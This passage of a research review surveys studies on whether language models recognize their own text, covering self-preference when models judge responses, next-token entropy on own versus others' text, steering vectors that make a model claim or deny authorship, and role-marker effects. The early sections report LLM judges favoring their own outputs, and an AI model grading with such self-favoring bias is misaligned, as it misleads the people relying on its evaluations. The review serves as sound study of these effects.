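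Each model then judged its own responses against equally good ones and saw each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured how often it chose its own response both times. They subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model chose a designated response both times when other models had written both responses.

Of the 20 models, eight favored their own responses, nine favored other models' responses, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Seven models failed a basic test of judgment by picking the clearly better response less than 80% of the time. Among the other 13, six favored their own responses, five favored other models' responses, and two were close to neutral.

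The baseline can't remove general preferences for features such as length, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. It includes each pair of other models' responses twice, once with each response as the designated one. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs in which the judge makes the same choice in both orders, regardless of which features it prefers. If LongCat writes and prefers long responses, it would still seem to favor itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could seem to favor its rivals if it preferred a feature that its own responses lacked.

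The negative scores are still evidence against a general rule that models prefer their own text, but they don't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized its responses. It might have failed to recognize them, recognized them and judged them more harshly, or preferred another style.

### Correcting one's own draft

In most of these experiments, nobody tells the judge which text is its own. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) instead gave models good evidence of authorship and tested whether they resisted valid corrections. The prompts contained instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters or including a particular word. A model wrote a draft that broke one of these instructions. The program then confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the problem without breaking another instruction.

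The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, with the draft as its own earlier turn. A model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation. Neither was told that a program had checked the edit. If writing a draft made models defensive about it, the model that wrote the draft would have rejected valid edits more often than the other model.

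Across 85 drafts by four models, the model that wrote the draft rejected 15.3% of the edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7). In 38 of the 39 cases where a model rejected an edit to its own draft, it cited a flaw in the edit. It said only once that it preferred the original. These stated reasons may not be what determined the decisions.

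The comparison is imperfect because some models were more likely than others to reject edits. Models from all four families rejected 14% to 18% of edits to their own drafts, but the models they were compared with rejected anywhere from 9% to 44%. Guey and Bougault say their sample can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. They also tested only mid-sized or older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

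The task may leave little room for self-preference. The prompt sets a clear standard, the edit changes only a small part of the draft, and there is no competing response. A model might readily accept such corrections and still favor its own essay over someone else's.

### What preference can show about recognition

A preference score can't replace a recognition test, because a model can favor its own text without recognizing it. The judges studied by Awuni and colleagues favored text by related models although they never saw their own, so apparent self-preference can come from a broader preference for familiar text. A model may also recognize its own text without favoring it. The models in the revision study had clear evidence that they had written the drafts and still showed no detectable bias.

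A correlation between self-recognition and self-preference could have several explanations. Recognizing its own text might increase a model's preference for it, or a model might label text as its own because it prefers that text. The text's predictability, its style, and whether the model agrees with it could also affect both. The fine-tuning experiments provide the best evidence that recognition can increase preference, but models used as judges don't normally get such fine-tuning.

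Labels allow a cleaner test because researchers can change what a judge is told about authorship without changing the text. Such tests show that changing the label can change the verdict. It is still unclear how often judges infer authorship when the text has no label and they aren't asked who wrote it.

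## Do models react to their own text without being asked?

A model's answer to "Did you write this?" depends partly on how readily the model claims authorship and which text it rates higher. In experiments published in May 2026, G. and Lindsey avoided asking the question and instead measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions at each position in a text. Post-trained models' predictions had lower entropy, meaning they were more certain, when the preceding text was the model's own. G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, but familiarity could explain much of it.

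### Chat and web text

G. and Lindsey compared entropy in ordinary chats and on web text. The chats began from 30 topics, and a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote the user's follow-up messages. Median entropy was 0.02 nats in the Assistant's replies and 1.74 nats on web text. If only two tokens were possible, 0.02 nats would mean the likelier one had a probability of about 99.7%. 1.74 nats is equivalent to an even choice among 5.7 tokens.

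This gap is weak evidence about authorship, because the two kinds of text also differ in format, subject and style. Machine-written answers are easy for post-trained models to predict, even when another model wrote them. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) reports that answers by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were easier for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama2-13B-chat to predict than human answers to the same questions.

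Post-training also makes a model's output more predictable. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. At the start of a reply, the branching factor could fall from about 12 in a base model to 1.2 in its post-trained counterpart, which corresponds to a drop in entropy from about 2.5 nats to 0.2. Low entropy in chat could therefore be a general effect of post-training, unrelated to who wrote the text.

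### Five models read one another's answers

To isolate the effect of authorship, G. and Lindsey had five models read one another's answers to the same 20 open-ended prompts, such as how vaccines work, what dark matter is and how to make a good cup of coffee. Software fed each model the finished text and recorded the entropy of each prediction, so the model reading the text didn't choose any tokens. If the prompt and format are unchanged, a model reading its own answer makes exactly the predictions it made while writing it.

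A made-up example with two models shows why every model has to read every answer.

| Reader | Entropy on A's answers | Entropy on B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 nats | 0.5 nats |
| Model B | 0.6 nats | 0.3 nats |

Each model has lower entropy on its own answers than on the other's, so A's answers aren't simply easier to predict. Each also has lower entropy on its own answers than the other model has on them, so A isn't simply the more confident model. Entropy averages 0.55 nats when a model reads the other's text and 0.25 nats when it reads its own. The difference of 0.30 nats is specific to the match between reader and author.

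In the real comparison, each post-trained model also had lower entropy on its own answers than on the others', while a base model showed no such gap. G. and Lindsey estimate that entropy is generally lower by a factor of three to four on a model's own text. A typical case would be 0.1 nats on its own text and 0.4 on other models' text.

This result does not follow automatically from the fact that a model chooses its tokens according to its own probabilities. That should make its own text less surprising to it than most other text, but entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before seeing it. A model could find every word of its own text unsurprising and still be as uncertain about the following word as it would be after someone else's text. The base model in this experiment was about equally uncertain in both cases.

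### Larger models and later training stages

Models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) showed almost no gap. At about 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own text. Developers often train large and small models differently, so size may not be the only cause.

G. and Lindsey also traced the effect through the training of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released versions from several stages of training. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes where the training text came from. The table lists these sources beside the entropy results.

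| Stage | Main training text | Entropy effect |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to predict example answers | Answers by other models, including QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 | Appears, but only in the assistant's turn |
| Preference training, which teaches it to favor the better of two answers | Pairs by other models, mostly Qwen3 32B and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B | Extends beyond the assistant's turn |
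| Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers | The model's own answers, scored by programs or a model judge | Grows larger |

Olmo 3 began reacting to its own text before it was trained on that text, when nearly all the answers it was learning from came from other models. G. and Lindsey found this surprising and have no complete explanation. They suggest a feedback loop in which fine-tuning makes the model more confident on text in the Assistant's format, so its replies contain more unsurprising tokens, and those tokens make its next predictions even more confident.

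A model fine-tuned on QwQ-32B's answers learns to write somewhat like QwQ-32B, so an apparent reaction to its own text might be a reaction to its teachers' style. Olmo 3's developers removed example answers that mentioned other AI developers, but the remaining answers still have the teachers' style. One could test this explanation by having the fine-tuned version read new answers by its teachers. If its entropy fell as much as on its own answers, the effect at that stage would not be specific to the model's own text.

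The order of events in Olmo 3 may not hold for other models. Yang and colleagues measured how much each training stage narrowed the output of an earlier generation, OLMo-2, when it wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and preference training lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, preference training lowered it more, by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning. These figures cover only the models' own text, so they don't measure how the gap between own text and other text changed.

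### How a surprising token changes the next prediction

Part of the effect seems to come from how models react to surprise. G. and Lindsey gave a model a fixed context and recorded the entropy of its next-token prediction, H. They then added one token with surprise S and recorded the entropy of the following prediction, H′. They repeated this with tokens from 20 positions in the model's ranking, from its top choice to unlikely but plausible continuations. Because the context stayed the same, only the added token could account for differences in H′.

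An approximately linear relation fitted the results:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The left side is the relative change in entropy. The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, which is how much more surprising the token was than the model should have expected on average. The coefficient a measures how strongly excess surprise affects entropy, and β is the relative change in entropy when a token is exactly as surprising as expected.

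The table applies the relation to the earlier context "The cat sat on the", which has an entropy of 0.80 nats, using a = 0.2 and two values of β. These coefficients are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Token added | Surprise | Relative excess surprise | Next entropy if β = 0 | Next entropy if β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.36 nats | −56% | 0.71 nats | 0.47 nats |
| sofa | 1.61 nats | +101% | 0.96 nats | 0.72 nats |
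| roof | 2.30 nats | +187% | 1.10 nats | 0.86 nats |

With β = 0, entropy falls after "mat" and rises after the other two. If the model samples the token itself, these changes cancel out on average and entropy stays near 0.80 nats, because the average surprise of a sampled token equals the entropy. With β = −0.3, average entropy falls to 0.56 nats, even though the tokens are no less surprising than expected.

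G. and Lindsey fitted the relation in three settings: a post-trained model about to begin a reply in chat, the same model reading web text without chat formatting, and its base model reading the same text. The coefficient a was similar in all three, but β was strongly negative in the chat setting and near zero in the other two. So both models became less decided after a surprising token, but only the post-trained model in a chat became more decided after an ordinary one.

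Through this relation, authorship could affect entropy without the model identifying an author. Another writer's words often surprise the model more than its own would have, and the extra surprise raises the entropy of its next prediction. In the three-word language used earlier, the model's own text averaged 0.90 nats of surprise and the other writer's averaged 1.15, about 28% more. With a = 0.2, reading the other writer's text would raise entropy by about 5.5% per token on average, compared with reading the model's own.

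The negative β that G. and Lindsey measured could be a sign that the model treats a chat reply as its own action. But in chat, the added token was the first token of the reply, which G. notes elsewhere is hard to predict under any prompt. Entropy might therefore drop after it only because the start of a reply makes the rest easier to predict. Repeating the test in the middle of replies, with text by several authors, would help separate these explanations.

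### Changing the surprise signal

A fitted relation doesn't prove that surprise causes the change in entropy, because an unusual token might also change the subject, for example. G. and Lindsey therefore changed the network's internal activity directly while keeping the text the same.

They first recorded activations, the numbers that a network passes from layer to layer, at many positions in a text. They grouped these by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged each group, which gave a series of points from low to high surprise. They then shifted the model's activations towards one of these points throughout the first half of its 80 layers. Shifting them towards low surprise lowered the entropy of the output, and towards high surprise raised it. The surprise signal therefore affects how certain the model is about the next token.

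The activations also contain a signal for how uncertain the model is about the next token, but steering along it had almost no effect on that uncertainty. Moving the signal across a range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text. Steering the surprise signal over a comparable range changed entropy by roughly the size of that range. This makes it less likely that steering any signal in this way would have produced the same change in entropy as steering the surprise signal.

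The steering test shows that surprise can change entropy, but it doesn't measure how much of the entropy gap between the model's own text and other text is due to surprise. G. and Lindsey attribute only part of the gap to surprise, and they don't know how the network turns a signal about the last token into a more or less confident prediction.

They also found that post-training had changed the signals themselves, at least in chat. They compared the directions of eight signals for surprise and entropy using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. When the base and post-trained models both read web text, the similarity was between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the signals. When the post-trained model wrote chat replies, its similarity to the base model was negative for all eight. The network could be handling its own output differently, but the replies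 were also the only text in chat format, so the format alone might account for the change.

### A base model at low temperature

Even a base model's predictions can become more certain as it reads its own output, depending on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probabilities of "mat", "sofa" and "roof" change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

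G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue 20 web texts at each of several temperatures. At temperature 1, the model's entropy stayed roughly flat as the text grew, but at lower temperatures it declined steadily. The temperature was constant within each run, so it alone can't explain the decline.

The relation between surprise and entropy predicts this decline. At temperature 0.5, the token after "The cat sat on the" would have an average surprise of 0.49 nats under the original probabilities, 39% below the expected 0.80. With a = 0.2 and β = 0, entropy would fall by about 8% on average after that token. As unsurprising tokens accumulate, the model's predictions become more certain, even though this base model had shown no special reaction to its own text.

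This may also explain an apparent conflict with Yang and colleagues, who found that base models, like post-trained ones, usually became more predictable as they wrote. Yang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, but only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. In the cat example, this would exclude "roof" and reduce the average surprise to 0.64 nats. Their base models were therefore also reading text that was less surprising than the models' full probabilities implied.

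Repetition is another possible cause of the decline. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that repeating a sentence makes further repetition especially likely when the sentence had a high initial probability. Sampling at low temperature produces many such sentences, and a model stuck in a loop assigns high probability to each next token.

A base model doesn't always become more certain of the next token when it reads its own output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes base models whose entropy, a measure of this uncertainty, rises as they generate text. One sample, with an entropy of 7.6, had broken down into scraps of code and web addresses.

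### Recognition or familiarity?

Lower entropy could result from either familiarity or recognition. Familiarity here means that a text resembles what the model would expect, which makes its predictions sharper. Recognition would also require the network to detect that the text is its own and respond to that fact.

The comparison among five models rules out the simplest versions of the familiarity explanation. The models read machine-written answers to the same prompts, so the gap can't be explained by a difference in subject, a general preference for machine text, or one model's answers being easier for all the models. Each model may still be most familiar with its own way of writing. That would produce exactly the observed pattern, because a model's own text is the text it predicts best.

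Some results from Yang and colleagues favor this explanation. They had the base model Llama-3-70B write answers, but whenever its uncertainty about the next word (its entropy) was high, the smaller post-trained model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the word. The base model's entropy fell quickly, so most of the supplied words came near the start. A few words in an assistant's style were enough to lower it, even though they came from another model.

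Given the same result, the lack of a gap in base models doesn't prove that they are insensitive to their own writing. A base model may become more certain when it reads the conventional answers of post-trained models, which would offset any similar effect from its own text.

An increase in entropy isn't a reliable sign of another author, either. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, models planned a task and then received a report on their progress. In one case, a warehouse robot was carrying a fragile package along a corridor. If the report had a cart blocking the way, the models were usually less certain about what to write next than if everything had gone to plan. The effect was small, and sometimes close to zero, in the most heavily post-trained models. Replacing the report with random characters also raised entropy. Unexpected news, nonsense and an unfamiliar style can all raise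 entropy, and entropy alone doesn't distinguish among them.

Models' claims about authorship don't follow entropy closely, as G. found with famous texts. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), the correlation between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's claims and perplexity was never above 0.16, and the model usually did worse than perplexity alone would have. If low entropy is a form of recognition, the model often doesn't use it when asked who wrote a text.

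The evidence so far suggests that post-trained models predict differently when the preceding text is their own, and that their sensitivity to surprise contributes to the difference. The negative β in chat hints at something beyond familiarity, but the position of the measurement weakens this evidence. A stricter test would use passages by other authors that are exactly as surprising to a model, relative to its expectations, as its own text. If entropy were still lower on its own text, token-level familiarity alone could not explain the gap.

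The choice of prompts also limits the result. Most of the 20 prompts ask for a standard explanation, such as what causes earthquakes or how airplanes stay in the sky. Post-trained models tend to answer such questions in a settled way, which could make their own answers unusually predictable to them. The gap might be smaller or larger for fiction, code or an argument with a user. With so few prompts, a few stock answers could also strongly affect the averages.

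G. and Lindsey acknowledge that their models were well behind the strongest available, and they ran some of the experiments only on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, from 2024. The gap grew with size among the models they tested, but that doesn't establish how large it is in the leading models of late 2026. Outsiders can't easily measure it in models whose developers don't expose token probabilities. The experiments also didn't cover agents, which read their own messages mixed with files and the output of other programs, so the author of the text can change every few lines. It is unknown how quickly a model's entropy would change in response.

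## What happens inside a model when it claims or disclaims a text?

Researchers can make a model claim almost any text as its own by adding one pattern to its activations. Subtracting the same pattern makes the model deny writing texts it did write. A model's activations can also distinguish its text from human writing even when its answers don't. Some models say they wrote a message mainly because of its role marker, even if the words came from elsewhere.

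### Directions, probes and edits

At each layer of a network, every token has a list of activations, typically thousands of numbers long. A direction is a fixed list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products gives the projection, which measures how far the activations point along the direction.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the difference in means as a common way to find a direction. Researchers record activations for two kinds of text, average each kind and subtract one average from the other. Suppose each token had only two activations, with averages of (2.0, 1.0) for the model's own texts and (1.4, 1.8) for other texts. The direction would be v = (0.6, −0.8). A new text with activations h = (3, 1) has a projection of 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.0, and one with (1, 2) has a projection of −1.0, so the first looks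 more like the model's own.

A classifier that reads activations in this way is called a probe. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. *Line of Sight* (2025), which examines models that process images, notes that probes often find features with no causal role. Researchers therefore edit the activations and see whether the output changes:

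steering: h → h + αv

removal: h → h − (h · v)v

In the example, steering with α = 3 changes the second text's activations from (1, 2) to (2.8, −0.4) and its projection from −1.0 to 2.0. Removing the direction changes the first text's activations from (3, 1) to (2.4, 1.8), which have a projection of zero.

If steering a model along a direction makes it claim a text, that direction can cause claims, and if removing the direction stops the claims, the model was relying on it. Steering alone is weaker evidence, because a large push may put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. Careful experimenters also try random directions and unrelated questions to check that the edit hasn't simply disrupted the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes truthfulness, refusal and sentiment as concepts that correspond to directions, and examines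 why steering along such directions can fail.

### A vector for "I wrote this"

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Nina Panickssery looked for a direction that controls claims of authorship. (Arjun Panickssery led the study of news summaries.) They used the same two news datasets, a set of short answers based on Wikipedia, and continuations of human-written passages from the Situational Awareness Dataset.

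The researchers first checked whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct could recognize its own text. When shown pairs of texts, it distinguished its own from human ones in all four datasets. But its news summaries were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones, and it used length as a cue. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could barely distinguish its own texts from those of other post-trained models. It could still distinguish its own texts from human ones, though usually less well than before.

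They then showed the model one text at a time, along with the original instructions and source. The table shows how often the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human-written one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Texts | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSUM summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
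| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% |

Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the model learned during post-training what its own writing looks like. The two models' use of length fits this explanation. Both wrote longer texts than the humans did, but the base model took length as a sign of another author, while the post-trained model took it as a sign of its own work.

However, a base model has not been trained to answer questions addressed to "you", so it may fail this test even if it has the relevant information. The vector that the researchers later found responded more strongly to self-written text in the base model too, but there its response was unrelated to the model's answers.

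The researchers built the vector from 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, for which the model had correctly identified both authors. They averaged the activations for each kind of text near the point where the model was about to answer, and took the difference between the two averages. They also removed any part of the vector that merely favored answering "A", "yes" or "I".

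Adding the vector at a suitable strength in layers 14 to 16, near the middle of the network, made the model claim every text as its own. For example, the model attributed a passage about US election lawsuits to a journalist without the vector, but said it had written the passage itself when the vector was added. Subtracting the vector from the same layers made the model deny writing any of the texts.

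Removing the vector reduced the share of texts the model claimed as its own from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who wrote them. The model therefore seems to rely on the vector for many, but not all, of its claims. Removal had no effect on the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as whether a text contained a person's name. Adding the vector at layer 16 didn't affect those answers either, although subtracting it at high strength had a modest effect.

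In another experiment, the researchers changed the model's activations only on the text it was judging, not at the point where it answered. This also changed its verdicts, even when it compared two texts and had to answer "1" or "2". The vector therefore can't work only by making the model more inclined to say "yes".

What the vector represents is less clear. The texts that activated it most were friendly and supportive, such as advice about regaining control of one's life. Those at the other extreme included angry forum posts and technical prose. Because the researchers built the vector by comparing the model's text with human text, it may represent assistant-like writing in general rather than this model's writing in particular. The vector also affected answers to questions that weren't about authorship. When asked who was Optimus Prime, Tesla's humanoid robot, the steered model chose "I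 am".

Steering with the vector also affects the model's claims more than the vector normally does. In the unedited model, the vector's activation on a text explained only about 1% to 2% of the variation in the model's probability of claiming that text. Its activation at the point where the model answers tracks the claim much more closely. The researchers may therefore have found something close to the final decision, but not most of what leads to it.

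### Information that the answer doesn't use

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Cognitive Surgery* why models do so badly with single texts. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The texts were answers by these models, ChatGPT and human experts to questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. When asked whether they had written a given answer, the three models were right 39.4%, 48.7% and 48.8% of the time on average.

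Their activations still differed by author. When Qwen3-8B read 400 texts from each source, its final-layer activations formed fairly distinct clusters. Asking about authorship separated Qwen's own texts more clearly from the others but made human and ChatGPT texts harder to separate from each other.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor answers to information lost when the network converts its last activations into word probabilities. That conversion does discard a lot, but a yes-or-no answer needs very little information, and nothing about the conversion prevents a model from learning to preserve it. Qwen's answers may have kept some of the information. Qwen was right only 31.9% of the time when the other texts came from Llama. If its answers were all "yes" or "no", reversing them would have made it right 68% of the time. Unclear answers counted as wrong could also explain part of the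 low score.

The researchers then used the activations to correct the answers. They used labeled examples to find 64 directions that best described the activations for a model's own texts, and another 64 for texts by another author. For each new text, they compared how strongly the activations projected onto the two sets, then pushed the final activations towards the word for the author whose set matched more strongly.

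| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After, own text vs. human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.4% | 83.3% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 48.8% | 88.0% | 98.3% |

Zhou and colleagues describe this as awakening an ability in the model. But the software predicts who wrote the text and then makes the model give that answer, so the later scores measure how well the software reads the activations, not whether the model can use the same information by itself. The information is also not always strong. Qwen's activations separated its texts from Llama's only 65.7% of the time.

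Ardoin and colleagues (June 2026) found a much clearer separation in very short texts. They had four small models summarize 8,192 BBC articles in a sentence or two. They averaged a model's activations over all tokens in each summary, then trained a linear classifier on these averages to distinguish the model's summaries from human ones. The table compares the classifier's AUROC with that of perplexity, where guessing gives 0.5.

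| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.323 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.479 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.475 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.523 |

Perplexity helps identify a text's author only when the model also has the prompt, but a classifier trained on the model's activations can identify the author without it. The comparison favors the classifier because it learned from thousands of labeled summaries, while perplexity is a single number that needs no training. Still, simple surface features don't explain the classifier's success. Its accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point when the researchers removed capitals and punctuation and kept only pairs of similar length. Classifiers trained on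 one kind of news also worked on others.

In this study, "self" mostly means machine-written rather than human-written, so the result is little evidence about whether a model's activations identify that particular model. The classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B was 98.0% accurate on that model's summaries and 98.7% accurate on Ministral's, where the correct answer was "machine-written". A classifier that recognized only Llama's own summaries would have rejected Ministral's. Ministral's classifier was more selective, with 99.9% accuracy on Ministral's own summaries and 77% to 81% on those by the Llama models, but it still accepted many texts by other models.

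Ardoin and colleagues also never asked the models who had written the summaries. Ackerman and Panickssery did, using similar one-sentence BBC summaries and a slightly older Llama model of the same size. Without the article or instructions, their model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own summary than for the human one only 40.6% of the time. The models and experiments differ, but the contrast between 40.6% and an AUROC of 0.992 suggests that much of the information about authorship doesn't affect the answer. The same model did better on longer texts without any context, scoring 65.6% on continuations and 62.3% on answers to Quora questions.

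Ardoin and colleagues also watermarked text by adding a random vector to a model's activations at every token as it wrote. They used a different vector for each copy of the model, which gave each copy's text a slightly different character. When a copy without an added vector later read the text, its activations shifted towards the vector used to write it. For text by Llama-3.1-8B, a trained classifier identified which of two vectors had been used 99.1% of the time, and comparing the direction of the activations with the vectors worked 84.6% of the time. This shows that a change inside a model can leave a trace in its text that the same model's activations recover from the words alone. It differs from natural recognition because someone has to add the vector and know what to look for.

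### One text under three role markers

Unlike the studies above, which varied who wrote the text, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the text the same and varied its role marker in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*. They prepared 150 neutral descriptions of about 50 to 65 tokens, such as an account of a ledger page with three entries. They presented each description as an assistant message, a user message and a system message. They then asked the model whether it, the user or the system had written the message.

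The models had not generated any of these messages in the conversation. "You" counted as the right answer whenever the message had the assistant's role marker, so a model could score perfectly by reading the role markers, without knowing anything about its own writing.

Li and colleagues first tested whether models internally mark messages in their own role. At each layer, they compared the activations for the three versions of a text:

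R = distance between user and system versions / average distance of the assistant version from those two

If the user and system versions were 1 unit apart and the assistant version was 4 units from each, R would be 0.25. A small R means that the assistant version is much farther from the other two than they are from each other. The researchers calculated the same ratio for the other two roles and counted a layer as carrying the mark if the assistant's ratio was the smallest for at least 80% of the test texts. They counted a model as having the mark if at least one layer after the first third of the network carried it.

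Of 25 open-weight models, 13 had the mark, and seven of those also used it to answer the question. If the mark were unrelated to the answers, the chance that all seven would be among the 13 would be about 0.4%. The table shows how often each of the seven answered "you" in the mode where it did best.

| Model | Assistant message | User or system message, whichever was higher |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 0% |
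| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 17% | 5% |

The bar for recognition was low, since a model needed only a 10-point gap between its own role and the others. EXAONE passed even though it disclaimed most of the messages in its own role. The form of the conversation also affected the results. In the main test, the message opened the conversation, which is unusual for an assistant, and Gemma-4-31B showed no mark. When the message followed a user's request instead, Gemma-4-31B had the mark and used it.

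The researchers then edited the mark in six of the seven models. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions differed most. To remove the mark, they replaced the assistant message's values along those directions with the user version's values. The models then said "you" at most 7% of the time. To create the mark, they did the reverse with a user message. This made every model more likely to claim the user's message, closing 60% of the gap between the two roles for gpt-oss-20b and 9% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Edits along random directions had much smaller effects. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, so the edits had not broken their ability to read or calculate.

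The same edits could change what a model did in a game that never asked about authorship. In one message, the writer claimed to have chosen a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if that message had the assistant's role marker, and make a guess if it had the user's. Removing the mark cut the share of games in which gpt-oss-20b acted as the player with the number by 53 percentage points, and adding it to a user message raised the share by 56 points. Some of the edits had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B, so the mark is probably not the only thing that determines which role a model plays.

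### An empty block

A model's apparent knowledge of its role can come partly from small formatting details. Qwen3.8-27B's chat format puts an empty reasoning block, where written reasoning would have gone, before each earlier assistant message but not before user or system messages. When Li and colleagues removed this block and left the message's words and assistant label unchanged, the probability that the model claimed a message in its own role fell from 0.79 to 0.10, and the mark remained in only nine of the 64 layers, all early.

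This drop occurred when the model answered without reasoning first. When it reasoned first, it still claimed 63% of the messages after the researchers removed the block, so it could then use the role label. The gpt-oss models also depended less on their extra formatting. When the researchers hid this formatting from later tokens, gpt-oss-20b's claims fell from 77% to 61%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 97% to 94%.

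Li and colleagues argue that the mark is more than formatting, because copying it into a user message makes the model claim that message even though it lacks the extra tokens. But the copied activations may contain the effects of those tokens, so this doesn't show that the role label alone produced the mark. Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B provide better evidence, because they have the mark even though their formats add nothing to assistant messages. However, neither model uses the mark to answer the question, and all seven models that use it in the main test have extra formatting.

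Formatting also complicates the comparison with older Qwen models. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B share Qwen3.8-27B's architecture but don't have the mark, which Li and colleagues conjecture may come from training as an agent. The older models' formats also lack the empty block, and without that block and without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B looks much like them. The models still differ when they reason first, since the older two claim at most 2% of messages in their own role.

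### Different meanings of "self"

These four studies measured different things under similar names.

| Study | What counted as the model's own | What it was compared with | What decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman and Panickssery | Text the model generated | Mainly human text | The model's answer |
| Zhou and colleagues | Text the model generated | Text by people and other models | Software reading the activations |
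| Ardoin and colleagues | Text the model generated | Human text | A classifier reading the activations |
| Li and colleagues | Any message with the assistant's role marker | The same message with another role marker | The model's answer |

Their findings are compatible, because a model could use both a text's style and its role marker. G. and Lindsey found signs of this in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Besides reacting to its own answers, the model had lower next-token entropy when an answer appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's. Each effect occurred without the other. G. and Lindsey also replaced the assistant's replies in a chat with another model's while keeping the format the same, and found that the internal signals for surprise and entropy pointed in largely different directions. The chat format alone therefore doesn't explain why those signals change when a model reads its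 own replies.

These cues might contribute to a single decision about authorship. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the text activated the authorship vector most strongly in layers 4 to 6, even without a question. The vector became closely linked to the answer only in layers 14 to 16, just before the model responded. Li and colleagues found that models read the role mark mainly from the tokens that close a message, before the last third of the layers. When G. steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct along an entropy direction, its claims changed mostly because of activations outside the text it was judging. All three results suggest that a model collects evidence while reading and judges authorship afterwards. It may also compare the text with what it had intended to say. G. and Lindsey found that this comparison uses a separate pathway from the surprise signal.

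Sometimes neither style nor the role marker shows who produced something. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six models on pairs of words. In some pairs, the user supplied both words and the model repeated the second. In others, the model generated the second word. The second word appeared in the model's reply either way, so the model had to check whether the user had written it first. When asked immediately, the models always recognized the words they had generated. When asked after a whole series of pairs, without feedback, they correctly identified the source of only 38% of their own words and 76% of the user's. They tended to attribute words to the user, even though the earlier conversation was still in their context.

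Nobody has yet tested whether the authorship vector and the role marker are part of the same mechanism. The two studies used different models, and Ackerman and Panickssery's main tests placed the text in the user's message, where the role marker gives the model no reason to claim it. A direct test would vary both the text's author and its role marker in one model, then remove each signal in turn. If both signals feed into a single decision, removing the authorship vector should also reduce claims based only on the role marker.

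## Can a model tell when words were put into its own turn?

Some models can when asked. In tests from 2026, Claude models noticed a fair share of the text researchers had inserted into their turns, while most other models noticed little. Hardly any model remarked on an insertion unprompted. Much of what the models noticed was style, but some experiments suggest that a model can also compare a reply with what it had been about to say.

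This is the narrowest of the four questions about authorship. The role marker doesn't help the model answer it, but the model can still use what its network computed while reading the request that led to the reply.

### A benchmark of small preferences

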